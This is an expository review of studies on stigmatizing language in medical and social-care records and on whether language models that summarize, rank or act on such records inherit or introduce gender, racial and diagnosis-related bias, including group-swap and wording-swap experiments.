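Estimates from far larger collections of medical notes put the share containing stigmatizing language anywhere from under 1% to 71%. Nearly all of that range seems to come from what researchers chose to count.

*Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* (Lee, Aysola and colleagues, 2024) has the highest figure. The researchers searched 54,936 admission notes from three hospitals in the north-eastern United States for 13 terms that mark a statement as the patient's own or as uncertain. The terms include "claims", which occurred in 0.27% of notes, and "denies" and "reports", which each occurred in about 42%. Many doctors would call "reports" the neutral choice. The researchers argue that "the patient reports numbness" lets the writer stay noncommittal in a way that "the patient had numbness" does not. That is true, but "reports" also tells the next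 reader where the information came from. A summary that drops the word removes both what this study counts as doubt and the record that nobody else confirmed the symptom.

Beach and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, searched about 13 million clinical notes for terms that cast doubt on a patient's sincerity or competence and found them in 0.82%. *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* found stigmatizing terms in 0.6% of 15 million notes, and *Echoes of Biases* (2023) found them in 21.5% of intensive care notes. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites another large study with rates of 42.8% to 59.1%, depending on the type of note.

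The closest study to a count of plainly judgemental words in hospital notes is Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou's *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (2022). They searched 48,651 admission notes about 29,783 patients at one academic medical centre in 2018 for terms that published guidelines on diabetes, substance use and chronic pain advise against, such as "noncompliant" and "drug seeking". They report such language in 2.5% of notes. The level is uncertain, because their table lists 5,768 uses of "abuse" and 1,293 of "refused" but only 1,197 flagged notes. The 2.5% figure therefore seems to rest on a narrower rule than the printed word list suggests.

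| Study | Notes | What counted | Share of notes | Group difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Himmelstein and colleagues | 48,651 admission notes | Terms that guidelines advise against | 2.5% | 0.67 points higher for Black than White patients, adjusted |
| Lee and colleagues | 54,936 admission notes | 13 terms including "denies", "reports" and "claims" | 71.0% | Adjusted odds 1.21 times as high for Black as for White patients |
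| Beach and colleagues | About 13 million notes from four departments | Terms undermining sincerity or competence | 0.82% | Adjusted odds 1.29 times as high for Black as for White patients |
| *Echoes of Biases* | 569,498 intensive-care notes | Stigmatizing language | 21.5% | 24.2% of notes about Black patients |
| *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* | 15.0 million notes | Stigmatizing terms | 0.6% | Adjusted odds 2.4 times as high for homeless patients |

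Despite the different definitions, all four studies that compared notes by race found more such language about Black patients. The odds ratios in the table are hard to compare with the percentages because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 69% of notes about White patients contained one of the 13 terms that Lee and colleagues counted, an odds ratio of 1.21 would mean that about 73% of notes about Black patients did. Beach and colleagues' terms appeared in 0.76% of notes about White patients, so a ratio of 1.29 implies about 0.98% for Black patients, or two extra notes in every thousand.

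Gaps of this size are hard to detect in a small audit. A hospital would need roughly 10,000 notes about each group to have an 80% chance of finding the difference that Himmelstein and colleagues measured. It would need about as many summaries if its summarizing tool passed the gap on unchanged. If the hospital audited 200 summaries and found no racial difference, it would learn almost nothing about inherited bias of this kind.

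A rate per note can also understate how often a summarizing model encounters stigmatizing terms. In the safety-net study, these terms appeared in 0.6% of notes but in the records of 3.1% of patients, because the average patient had about 18 notes in a year. Among homeless patients, 15.9% had at least one such note. A tool that summarizes a whole record could pick up a single remark from any of those notes, so the rate per patient matters more for that use.

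The language in patients' charts often differed more by diagnosis than by race. *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools* (2025) found that the charts of patients with obesity contained 1.98 times as many stigmatizing labels and 2.14 times as many markers of doubt as those of other patients. For patients with post-traumatic stress disorder, the figures were 3.82 and 2.92. Patients with sickle cell disease showed no significant difference. The gap between Black and White patients can also depend on diagnosis. In the hospital that Himmelstein and colleagues studied, it was 0.67 percentage points across all notes, but 2.1 points among patients with diabetes and 2.2 among those with a substance use disorder.

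Any of these words might be accurate. Patients who cannot afford insulin, for example, may stop taking it more often. The 2022 study adjusted for the severity of diabetes and of substance use, and Lee and colleagues adjusted for other illnesses, insurance and whether the patient had left against medical advice. But a hospital record contains no separate, unbiased account of whether the patient took the insulin. The estimates also depend a good deal on the choice of adjustments. In the study of credibility, the odds ratio for Black patients was 1.55 before adjustment, 1.46 after one set of adjustments and 1.29 after another.

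Even with a perfect method of adjustment, researchers must still choose which factors to hold equal. If poverty makes patients miss appointments and doctors then call them unreliable, a study that adjusts for insurance removes part of the difference that a later reader of the notes will see. The adjusted figure is a better estimate of how differently doctors treat similar patients, while the raw figure is a better guide to what a model will find in the records.

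Himmelstein and colleagues found that almost none of the variation in stigmatizing language was between clinicians, after adjusting for the patients and basic facts about the writers. This is evidence against the idea that a few prejudiced writers are responsible, and it suggests that retraining the clinicians who used the most stigmatizing language would not have removed much of it. Physicians with more experience did use slightly less such language, by 0.05 percentage points for each additional year of experience.

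These counts do not measure whether the words harmed anyone. Other staff read admission notes and may form their view of a patient from them, but finding out whether they did would require evidence beyond the notes.

### Patients on either side of a line

Singh found a way to compare patients who are physically almost the same but whom doctors label differently. Body mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, and a patient with a BMI of 30 or more counts as obese. Hospital software displays the category prominently. For someone 1.75 metres tall, a BMI of 29.9 and one of 30.1 are about 600 grams apart. The difference has no medical importance, but the second patient's record carries the word "obese".

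In *Deadly Stigma*, Singh (2026) uses this line for a regression discontinuity design. The method fits one trend to patients just below the cutoff and another to patients just above it, and measures the jump between the two trends at the line itself:

$$\tau = \lim_{b \downarrow 30} E[Y \mid \text{BMI} = b] \; - \; \lim_{b \uparrow 30} E[Y \mid \text{BMI} = b].$$

Here $Y$ is an outcome such as death in hospital, $b$ is the patient's BMI and $\tau$ is the effect of crossing the threshold of 30. An ordinary comparison of obese patients with thinner ones would mix the effect of the label with the effects of weight, diabetes and everything else that goes with obesity. Those things change gradually as BMI rises, so they cannot produce a sudden jump at exactly 30. The design therefore goes beyond correlation and addresses an objection that applies to every count so far, that the people described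 may actually have differed.

Deaths in hospital jumped at the cutoff. In one version of the estimate, which excludes patients within 0.1 of the cutoff, mortality rose by 0.6 percentage points from a base of about 1%. Patients just above the cutoff also received less diagnostic effort than those just below it.

The reasoning fails if something else changes at 30, and Singh checked for that. Patients' age, number of other illnesses and predicted risk of death did not jump, although the share of women was slightly higher above 30, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Mortality also did not jump at 25, 35 or 40, where the software changes the category but not whether the patient is labelled obese. The label could still alter care for some reason other than stigma, for example because doctors attribute symptoms to weight in good faith, but the patient would miss the same tests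 either way.

To connect the deaths with stigma, Singh used a language model whose judgements physicians had validated to search the notes for wording that passed moral judgement, undermined the patient's credibility or stereotyped the patient. Among patients of the quarter of providers who used such language most, mortality rose by about 1.3 percentage points at the cutoff. Among other providers' patients, it rose by 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the two estimates is significant only at the 10% level in the main version of the analysis.

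The language in notes also changed at the BMI cutoff of 30. Notes by the most stigmatizing providers became about 4 percentage points more likely to contain stigmatizing wording, and notes by the others about 4 points less likely. Neither change is statistically significant at the 5% level in the main analysis, but the 8-point difference between them is. This is good evidence that some doctors write differently about nearly identical patients because of the obesity label, and much better evidence than comparing word counts in the charts of obese and non-obese patients could give. The result applies to people with a BMI close to 30 and can't simply be extended to race or gender, which have no cutoff.

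The wording of the discharge summaries could not have caused deaths during the hospital stays they describe, because doctors write them at the end of a stay, after the tests and treatment that might have saved the patient. The wording can reflect an attitude that was present during the stay. Clinicians who treat the surviving patients next read these summaries.

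## Experiments that change only the person's group

A group-swap test checks whether a model introduces bias when it summarizes care records. A researcher takes a record about a woman, makes a copy about a man with the same history, and has the model summarize both. The researcher repeats this for hundreds of records and looks for systematic differences between the two sets of summaries.

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) ran a test of this kind on assessments that social workers in a London local authority wrote between 2010 and 2020 about older people receiving care.

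### Making a clean copy

Rickman began with records for 3,046 people and used the answers to one question, which asks the social worker for a "pen portrait" of the person's needs. Some portraits have no sensible opposite-gender version, so Rickman removed those that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, as in a reference to a past mastectomy. Rickman also removed duplicates, portraits under 200 words, and portraits over 500 words, which were too long for the available computer.

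Swapping gendered words one by one causes errors because "her" sometimes becomes "him" and sometimes "his", and because gender appears in notes in many forms. Researchers can instead ask a language model to rewrite the whole text. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a benchmark of medical triage, gives instructions for this rewrite, which are to exchange pronouns, nouns such as "mother" and "husband", phrases such as "52-year-old male" and online shorthand such as "28F", and to keep everything else exactly as written.

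But a model that rewrites a note may also tidy it, and the tidying could cause a difference between the summaries. Rickman therefore had Meta's Llama 3 first reproduce each portrait with its spelling and punctuation corrected, then swapped the gender in that version. A program compared the number of sentences and the number of words in each sentence, ignoring gendered words, and Rickman discarded any pair that didn't match. Matching counts would not reveal a one-for-one substitution, such as "weak" for "frail", but Rickman reports that the words used in the later comparison of themes occurred equally often in both versions. The checks left 617 portraits, 361 originally about women and 256 about men. The average age of the people described was 82.5.

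Names complicate the swap because they signal more than gender. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, therefore changes the stated gender and the name separately. In one condition, "Keisha, 59-year-old female" becomes "Keisha, 59-year-old male". In another, Keisha becomes Aaliyah, also a typical name for a Black woman. This second change is a control because the patient's group stays the same, so any difference in the output is due to the particular name or chance.

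*Whose Story Gets Told?*, the study of life-story interviews, uses real people instead of invented ones. It compares summaries made without any stated group with summaries made after the researchers added the speaker's real group to the prompt. This measures the effect of stating a group at all, which differs slightly from the effect of calling the speaker a woman instead of a man.

### Comparing thousands of summaries

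Rickman tested Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both released in 2024, and two much smaller models from 2019, Meta's BART and Google's T5. Each model summarized both versions of all 617 portraits at six maximum lengths, which produced 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), a press release from Rickman's university, incorrectly gives the number of pairs as 29,616.

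Rickman measured sentiment with two existing programs. SiEBERT labels each sentence positive or negative, and Regard, designed to detect demographic bias, gives a score from 0 to 1. Bias in a program could be mistaken for bias in the summaries, so Rickman first ran the programs on the portraits themselves. Rickman dropped a third program because it scored the male and female versions differently even though only the gender had changed.

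The 48 summaries of one portrait are not independent, since a grim portrait tends to produce grim summaries whichever model writes them. Rickman's statistical model allows for this:

$$\text{sentiment}_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{LLM}_j + \beta_2\,\text{male}_j + \beta_3(\text{LLM}_j \times \text{male}_j) + \beta_4\,\text{length}_j + u_{i,\text{LLM}} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $i$ is the portrait and $j$ is one of its summaries. The term $u_{i,\text{LLM}}$ gives each portrait its own baseline under each language model, so the comparison is between summaries of the same portrait. BART is the reference model, so $\beta_2$ is the effect on BART's summaries of describing the person as a man, and $\beta_2 + \beta_3$ is the effect on another model's summaries. The last term is random variation.

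Rickman also compiled lists of terms about physical health, mental health, physical appearance and subjective judgement ("dirty", "rude"), and compared their total counts in men's and women's summaries. To compare individual words, Rickman used a regression that controlled for the portrait and the summary length. Some of the thousands of words tested would differ by chance, so a difference counted only if it passed both the regression and a separate test corrected for multiple comparisons.

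### Mr Smith and Mrs Smith

| Model | Regard, women minus men | SiEBERT, women minus men | Physical-health words, women / men | Mental-health words, women / men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.0069* | 0.042* | 14,391 / 15,065* | 3,351 / 3,623* |
| Llama 3 | −0.0021 | −0.0055 | 13,696 / 13,618 | 2,930 / 2,912 |
| BART | −0.0036 | 0.0094* | 6,735 / 6,734 | 1,608 / 1,704 |
| T5 | −0.0049* | −0.010* | 5,568 / 5,640 | 1,426 / 1,379 |

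\* Statistically significant at the 5% level, after correction for multiple comparisons in the case of word counts.

Gemma's summaries were more positive about women, and they used 5% more physical-health terms and 8% more mental-health terms for men with the same records. Local authorities allocate care according to need, so a summary that makes someone sound well can lead to them getting less help.

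In one pair of summaries, Gemma described Mr Smith, aged 84 and living alone, as having a "complex medical history", limited mobility and no care in place. When the same person was called Mrs Smith, Gemma also wrote that she lived alone, but added, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." In another pair, Gemma listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 for the man but wrote "subsequent health complications" for the woman. Gemma used "unable" (373 times to 276), "complex" (167 to 105) and "disabled" (18 to 1) more often for men than for women.

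These are the most striking examples. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, and those of men contained about one extra physical-health term for every five or six summaries. The gap for "complex" is about 17 uses per thousand summaries. On SiEBERT, women had roughly four more positive sentences per hundred. The sentiment scores are also weak evidence here, because Regard's and SiEBERT's had a correlation of only 0.09, and as summaries got longer, Regard's scores became more positive and SiEBERT's more negative. The word counts are better evidence because it is clear what they measure.

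The largest difference was in style. Gemma often opened a woman's summary with a phrase like "The text describes", and used the word "text" 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. In a very short summary, an opening like that may leave no room for a diagnosis. Most of the difference in health problems seems to come from Gemma leaving out women's conditions rather than inventing conditions for men. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms that were absent from the original portraits and found only 18 invented ones.

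The older models differed more in which facts they selected for men and women. T5 wrote that one man was reluctant to accept a cream for a rash. When the same person was presented as a woman, it wrote that she "occasionally refuses care" and is "verbally and physically abusive". Those phrases presumably came from the social worker's description, which both versions shared. If so, the model passed on the harsh wording only when the person was female. If bias is divided into inherited and introduced, this would count as introduced, although a human wrote the words.

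Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in sentiment, themes or any individual word. This is more informative than a null result from a small sample, because the margin of error around its SiEBERT result excludes gaps much larger than 1.4 sentences per hundred, well below Gemma's gap. But Llama 3 also made the gender-swapped copies, and discarding pairs in which it had changed more than the gender may have removed some of the portraits on which it was most sensitive to gender. Rickman also cites a study that found relatively high gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarized Wikipedia content. The result therefore supports little more than using Llama 3 over Gemma for portraits like these.

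Rickman got similar results from about 400 synthetic care notes, using the same models. No one appears to have published a repeat on models from 2025 or 2026. Newer group-swap tests in medicine mostly examine decisions rather than descriptions. *EQUITRIAGE* tests Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, among other models, on how urgently a patient needs treatment, and *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tests GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on diagnosis. It is still unclear whether current models describe Mr and Mrs Smith alike. A council could test this on its own records at fairly low cost, since Rickman has released the code.

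### Ranking résumés and summarizing them

Hiring is easier to test, because a researcher can put any name at the top of a résumé. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) separately tested how models rank résumés against a job advertisement and how they summarize résumés for a recruiter. They used 525 résumés that a model had written from real examples and 1,175 from a public collection. They gave each résumé first names typical of Black or White American men or women, always with the surname Williams.

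Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote the summaries. For every combination of model, summary length, point of view and randomness setting, the researchers tested whether the groups differed on reading ease, reading time, tone, subjectivity and Regard. Changing gender produced significant differences in at most 3% of tests, and changing race did so in up to 20%. For race, Mixtral 8x7B averaged 16.8% and Command-R showed no significant differences.

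These are percentages of tests, not of applicants. At one point, Seshadri and colleagues describe their worst case as 20% of the remaining candidates "being depicted in less preferable ways", but the measure can't establish that. A significant test means that the average over many résumés shifted on one measure. The shift could be tiny and could favour either group.

At the ranking stage, an embedding model converts each résumé and advertisement into a list of numbers, and the program ranks the résumés by how closely their numbers match the advertisement's. When the researchers changed the gender or race that a name signalled, an average of 46% of the résumés in the top five dropped out. Swapping one White woman's name for another's, as a control, had a similar effect, so the 46% figure does not by itself show discrimination. With one embedding model, mistral-embed, replacing line breaks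 with spaces displaced 73% of the résumés in the top five.

Much of the instability therefore has nothing to do with race or gender, but some of it does. With mistral-embed, changing a man's name to a woman's removed 63% of the top five, while the opposite change removed 28%. A general sensitivity to names would not produce such a large difference between the two. The other three embedding models showed the opposite pattern, so an employer could reverse the gender its ranking tool favours by changing supplier.

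Seshadri and colleagues also tried a stronger signal by having a model add activities to suit each name, so that Latoya Williams volunteered for Black Girls Code and Heather Williams for Girls Who Code. Compared with changing names alone, this raised the share of résumés dropping out by 16 percentage points when a White applicant became Black, and by 3 points for the opposite change. Real résumés contain such clues, but the activities are proxy terms, so this experiment changes more than the person's group.

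### The same models deciding and summarizing

*Discrimination by LLMs*, which found almost no effect of group on summaries, also gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o a decision task. Each of the 70 short texts described a request, such as one for a loan or a visa, and gave arguments for and against it. The models answered yes or no in English and Dutch while the applicant's age, gender and background varied. Both models favoured women, younger people and African Americans, most clearly when the text stated the group outright. In the most extreme case, GPT-4o's probability of answering yes in Dutch was 19 percentage points higher for African-American than for European-American applicants. Only 10 of the 70 requests counted towards that figure, because GPT-4o was nearly certain of its answer on the others.

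*Discrimination by LLMs* also tested summaries for bias. A model summarized each request, a program masked every word in the summary that revealed the applicant's group, and the researchers repeated the yes-or-no task using only the masked summary. If the summaries had presented one group's case more favourably, the answers should have differed between groups. Across both models and languages, there were 64 comparisons with the reference group, a 65-year-old European-American man. One difference was significant, for 25-year-olds with GPT-3.5 in English, and chance alone would produce about three.

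A model can therefore treat groups differently when it makes decisions about them and still summarize them alike. An organization that uses one model for both tasks needs to test it on each. However, the texts were only about 120 words long, which left little to omit. A model summarizing a 500-word care portrait has far more choice about what to leave out.

### What a clean result leaves out

When the outputs in a matched pair differ, the change of group caused the difference. But as *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* puts it, the design "cannot reveal" why the model responded to the change. Matching outputs are no evidence that inherited bias is absent.

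Suppose men and women behave alike, but social workers write "refuses care" in 8% of women's portraits and 4% of men's. Suppose also that a model always copies the phrase into its summary. The group-swap test will find no difference, because the phrase is in both the Mr Smith and the Mrs Smith version of each of those portraits. In ordinary use, though, the phrase will appear twice as often in women's summaries as in men's. Llama 3 could be such a model. A model that reproduces its source more faithfully is more likely to pass a group-swap test, but it will also carry over more of the social workers' bias.

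Rickman's data include portraits written about women and about men, each summarized under both labels. A researcher could estimate the inherited part by comparing summaries of the women's portraits with summaries of the men's under the same label. Rickman added each person's own age, gender and ethnicity to the sentiment analysis and found that they did not improve it. This is weak evidence against a large inherited gap in sentiment, but it doesn't rule out a gap in particular phrases, and a sample of 617 people is small for finding one.

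Most of the résumés offer no such opportunity. People write their own résumés, so these rarely contain one person's judgement of another, and researchers who generate résumés take care to leave out group differences. Rickman removed portraits that mentioned domestic violence, which kept the comparison clean but left out cases in which gender matters most, and a model might handle those badly.

### When a difference in wording changes a decision

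Rickman did not show the summaries to social workers, so it is unclear whether Gemma's wording would change anyone's care. A small average shift matters mainly for people close to a threshold. Omitting the word "complex" from Mrs Smith's summary probably won't affect the decision if she clearly qualifies for daily visits, but it might if she is a borderline case.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, examined this question for hiring, though with another model in place of the recruiter. Four models from 2024 wrote nearly a million summaries of synthetic résumés, with each résumé appearing under eight names that signalled different combinations of race and gender. Every summary had three factual sentences and a fourth assessing how well the applicant suited the job. Names barely affected the facts or the average sentiment, but they occasionally changed the fourth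 sentence a good deal. For the same applicant to a chief executive's post, Llama referred to "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and to "staff management" under a Black man's. A program that measures how far a text presents someone as taking the initiative scored the first sentence 0.08 and the second 0.90, though a human reader might hardly notice the difference.

Two models then scored each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. With a pass mark of 6, if $k$ of an applicant's eight versions pass, the share of name pairs that receive different decisions is

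$$\frac{k(8-k)}{28}.$$

If two versions pass and six fail, for example, 12 of the 28 possible pairs, or 43%, get different decisions. Averaged over 5,000 sets of eight, this share was 4.4% with either scoring model when it read the full summary. When the models read only the fourth sentence, the share rose to 8.8% with GPT-4o-mini and 10.2% with Gemma. Scoring the original résumés gave 5.6% with GPT-4o-mini and 2.9% with Gemma, so using the full summary instead did not consistently make decisions less stable.

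Scores based directly on the résumés consistently favoured some racial groups. When the scores were based only on the fourth sentence, they varied more between names, but no group clearly gained or lost on average. An audit of group averages would miss this instability, and a rejected applicant would have good reason to object to it. It still differs from laundered bias, which systematically disadvantages a group.

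Much of the instability occurs without any change of name. In 72% to 88% of the cases where swapping names greatly altered the fourth sentence, running the model again under the same name also greatly altered it. Any count of changed decisions therefore needs a baseline from repeated runs with nothing changed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites audits of emergency triage in which swapping gender changed 9.9% to 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. Some of those decisions might have changed even if the researchers had resubmitted the same record unchanged.

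Human readers may react differently from scoring models. Seshadri and colleagues asked six recruitment professionals to choose between summaries in 200 pairs. Four of the six preferred summaries that gave figures for an applicant's achievements, and the paired summaries also differed on the automated measures. The exercise supports the choice of measures, but because the researchers deliberately made the differences large, it doesn't show that changing a name produces a difference recruiters would notice.

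The missing experiment on care records would randomly give social workers either the Mr Smith or the Mrs Smith summary and compare the care they recommend. If the wording of women's summaries lowered the share of people given urgent priority from 22% to 20%, researchers would need about 6,500 independent decisions on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

An average could hide serious harm to a few people. BART ended one woman's summary by saying that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs". The man's summary was otherwise identical but did not include that sentence. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, too few for the difference to be statistically significant. Rickman points out that a care professional who reads that one sentence could still act on it.

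## Experiments that change only the wording

A harsh phrase in a care record affects someone's care only if it changes what the next reader does. To test this, researchers give each reader, whether a person or a model, either a neutral or a stigmatizing note about the same patient and compare the readers' decisions.

In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models notes of this kind. One of their invented patients closely resembles a man described in an experiment that Goddu and colleagues ran on human readers in 2018. Two researchers worked on both studies.

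### Doctors in training

Goddu and colleagues recruited 413 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) at an urban teaching hospital. Each read one of two versions of a note about a 28-year-old man who had come to the emergency department in pain from sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. The versions gave the same medical information but were worded differently in about 20 places. In the neutral note, the man "still has 10/10 pain". In the other, he is "insisting" that his pain is "still a 10". The researchers took the stigmatizing phrases from real records at the same hospital.

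Readers of the stigmatizing note had more negative attitudes toward the patient, averaging 20.3 on a scale from 7 to 35, compared with 25.1 for readers of the neutral note. The residents, about 180 of the participants, also chose his pain treatment, which the researchers scored from 2 (least aggressive) to 7. Treatment scores averaged 4.7 after the stigmatizing note and 5.3 after the neutral one. The article's abstract has different numbers, which a later correction replaced.

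Of those who read the stigmatizing note, 45% thought that its writer felt neutral or positive about the patient. Readers who did sense hostility could point to the wording that conveyed it, and together they identified almost all of the differences between the notes. A summary that turns "insisting that his pain is still a 10" into "pain reports of uncertain reliability" passes the doubt on to the next reader but removes the tone that might have prompted caution.

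A later trial found an effect in the same direction. Sheth, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees’ Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders*, randomly gave 366 students at three Chicago-area medical schools a neutral or a stigmatizing description of a patient in opioid withdrawal. The 191 who read the stigmatizing version chose less effective treatment on average. The wording explained 1.3% of the variation in the students' choices, or a difference of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Students who had been taught more about substance use chose better treatment, but their attitudes to such patients were no more positive.

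Both experiments used trainees and invented patients, so they don't measure how much such notes influence an experienced doctor who can also talk to the patient.

### Nine models and four patients

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, clinicians wrote a neutral note about each of four patients. One had sickle cell disease, one had obesity and a painful knee, one had cirrhosis (scarring of the liver), and one had symptoms of fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain that no scan or blood test can confirm. The researchers then replaced words, phrases or whole sentences with up to 21 stigmatizing alternatives, seven of each of three types. Some cast doubt on the patient's honesty or symptoms ("claims"), some blamed the patient for missed treatment or poor health ("failed to"), and some maligned the patient as difficult or socially undesirable ("narcotic dependent").

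Each patient's note had 15 versions. One was neutral, nine contained 1, 4 or 7 phrases of a single type, and five contained 1, 4, 7, 14 or 21 phrases of mixed types. Huang and colleagues ran every version with 128 combinations of name, age, gender and race, which made 15 × 128 = 1,920 queries per model and condition. The patient with sickle cell disease was always Black, so in that case they varied the partner's gender instead of race.

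The many queries cover very few notes. The 128 copies show that a result does not depend on one particular name, but significance tests that treat the copies as separate observations can't show whether the result would hold for a different note about the same condition. Agreement across four conditions and nine models is more persuasive than any of the p-values.

The models had to act as a clinician and choose one of four treatments, listed in shuffled order. The least responsive option scored 0, the two middle options each scored 50, and the fullest response scored 100.

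| Patient | 0 points | 50 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell disease | Ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller | Morphine 4 mg, or hydromorphone 1 mg | Hydromorphone 4 mg |
| Obesity and knee pain | Continue the current plan | MRI scan, or referral to a surgeon | Both |
| Cirrhosis | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also admit to hospital to remove excess fluid, or refer for transplant evaluation | Also do both |
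| Fibromyalgia symptoms | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also offer the drug pregabalin, or complete workplace forms | Also do both |

Suppose a model reads the 128 neutral notes about the knee and orders both the scan and the referral in 64 cases, but only one of them in the other 64. Its average is 75. If it then reads the stigmatizing notes and orders both in 32 cases, one in 64 and neither in 32, its average falls to 50, so the effect of the wording is −25.

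The score measures how much care the model recommends, and more care isn't always better. A doctor might hesitate to give the largest opioid dose to a man who has fallen asleep and isn't keeping his oxygen mask on. But both versions of the note include those facts, so the facts alone can't explain why a model would recommend less care after reading one version than after reading the other.

Huang and colleagues also had the models complete a ten-item questionnaire designed for health workers about their attitudes to patients. Its items include how much the respondent likes the patient and how likely the patient is to exaggerate discomfort.

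### How the models responded

All nine models tended to recommend less care when given stigmatizing language, although some hardly changed their choices for some conditions. A single phrase significantly lowered both treatment and attitude scores, and the scores kept falling as the number of phrases rose to seven. The single-phrase result is the most relevant to ordinary records because Himmelstein and colleagues found any of their listed terms in only one in 40 admission notes, so a real note with 21 such phrases must be very rare.

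Doubt reduced treatment the most, with blame and maligning somewhat behind. Blame worsened attitudes the most, followed closely by maligning, and doubt worsened them the least. The order may differ because the two measures depend on different judgments. The decision to give a strong painkiller depends on whether the patient is really in pain, which the word "claims" calls into question. The attitude questionnaire covers how likely the patient is to ignore medical advice or abuse drugs, and readers can practically take the answer from phrases such as "noncompliant".

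For the same reason, the fall in attitude scores is hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues conclude that stigmatizing language degrades a model's underlying representation of the patient even when its treatment decision stays fair, but they did not examine the models' internals. A model that rates a man as likely to misuse drugs after reading that he "frequently overuses" oxycodone may just be using the information in the note.

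Treatment scores fell most for fibromyalgia, followed by obesity, cirrhosis and sickle cell disease, but attitude scores fell most for sickle cell disease. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model has fewer objective findings to weigh against the doubt in fibromyalgia cases, and that standard protocols for sickle cell pain may have protected those patients' treatment.

Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 reduced treatment most, and GLM-5.0 reduced it least. Attitude scores fell most for Gemini 3.0 Flash and least for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A hospital that chose a model for its sympathetic questionnaire answers would therefore not necessarily get the one with the steadiest treatment decisions.

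Wording had a far larger effect than the patient's name, age, gender, race or partner. Huang and colleagues infer that the main cause of unequal care from AI is shifting from overt prejudice about groups to the language of the record. The experiment can't establish this, because the average gap between groups also depends on how often the phrases occur in each group's notes. If a phrase lowered a patient's score by 20 points, the racial difference in frequency that Himmelstein and colleagues measured, 0.67 percentage points, would create an average gap of only 0.0067 × 20 ≈ 0.13 points. A model that took one point off every Black patient's score would create a gap more than seven times as large. But a patient whose note contains the phrase would still lose all 20 points.

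### Tone and content

The versions had identical objective findings, such as vital signs and laboratory results, but the patients' histories sometimes differed. Huang and colleagues cite the identical findings as the reason that differences between the versions were "solely attributable to the linguistic perturbation".

| Patient | Neutral note | Stigmatizing note | What changes besides tone |
|---|---|---|---|
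| Sickle cell disease | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" | How often he takes extra, and whether he runs out |
| Cirrhosis | "was not able to make the appointment" | "no-showed" | Whether something prevented him from coming |
| Fibromyalgia symptoms | Stopped duloxetine because he "did not find it to be effective" | "noncompliant with duloxetine" because it "doesn't work" | Whether he gave the drug a proper trial |
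| Fibromyalgia symptoms | "eager to try pregabalin" so that he can exercise | "refuses to try an exercise program unless he can get pregabalin" | Whether he sets a condition |

The fibromyalgia pairs differ in content that is directly relevant to the decision, since one option was to offer pregabalin. A doctor has more reason to try a second drug when the first has failed than when the patient may never have taken it properly. The neutral version is also more sympathetic, describing the patient as "understandably frustrated". Treatment scores fell most for fibromyalgia, and these differences in content may be part of the reason.

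Some versions differ in what they leave out. In the neutral sickle cell note, the man had difficulty getting to an appointment because he has moved house and must push his own wheelchair three blocks from the bus stop. The stigmatizing note also mentions the move and the wheelchair, but doesn't give them as the reason he "no-showed".

Differences in content can't easily explain the whole effect. "His symptoms have not improved" and "He claims that his symptoms have not improved" record the same complaint, and many of the doubt phrases are of this kind. Since doubt affected treatment more than blame or maligning did, much of the effect probably comes from how the notes present the patient's credibility. But the neutral sentence removes the attribution to the patient as well as the doubt. A third version, "He reports that his symptoms have not improved," would show whether models react to the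 doubt or only to the symptom being unconfirmed.

One could also defend the mixture of tone and content as realistic, because a writer who dislikes a patient may well both leave out the bus stop and choose a harsher verb. The experiment is good evidence of how a model responds to a biased note, but weaker evidence of the effect of biased words alone. An organisation that replaced every "claims" with "reports" should not expect to remove the whole difference.

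*Artificial Intolerance* says in its summary that models "inherit and exacerbate" human biases. The experiment supports "inherit" but not "exacerbate", because showing amplification would require human readers of the same notes, and there were none. The models' results for the sickle cell patient can't be compared directly with those of the residents studied by Goddu and colleagues. The residents chose from the same four painkillers, but they read a different note about a younger man, and their score also included a second treatment decision. A fall of 0.6 on their scale therefore can't be set against a fall on the models' scale from 0 to 100. Giving the four pairs of notes to residents would be an inexpensive way to settle the question.

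The models chose treatments and did not write summaries. The results therefore show how a stigmatizing note can influence a decision, but not whether the same phrases would survive in a summary.

### Reasoning and rewriting

The main experiment switched off reasoning, the intermediate text a model writes before it answers, or used the lowest setting for the three models that always reason. The results therefore describe models using little or no reasoning, and a hospital might choose a different setting for a hard case.

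For each condition, Huang and colleagues tested two remedies on the model that had shown the largest effect: DeepSeek for sickle cell disease, Qwen for obesity, Gemini for cirrhosis and Llama 4 for fibromyalgia.

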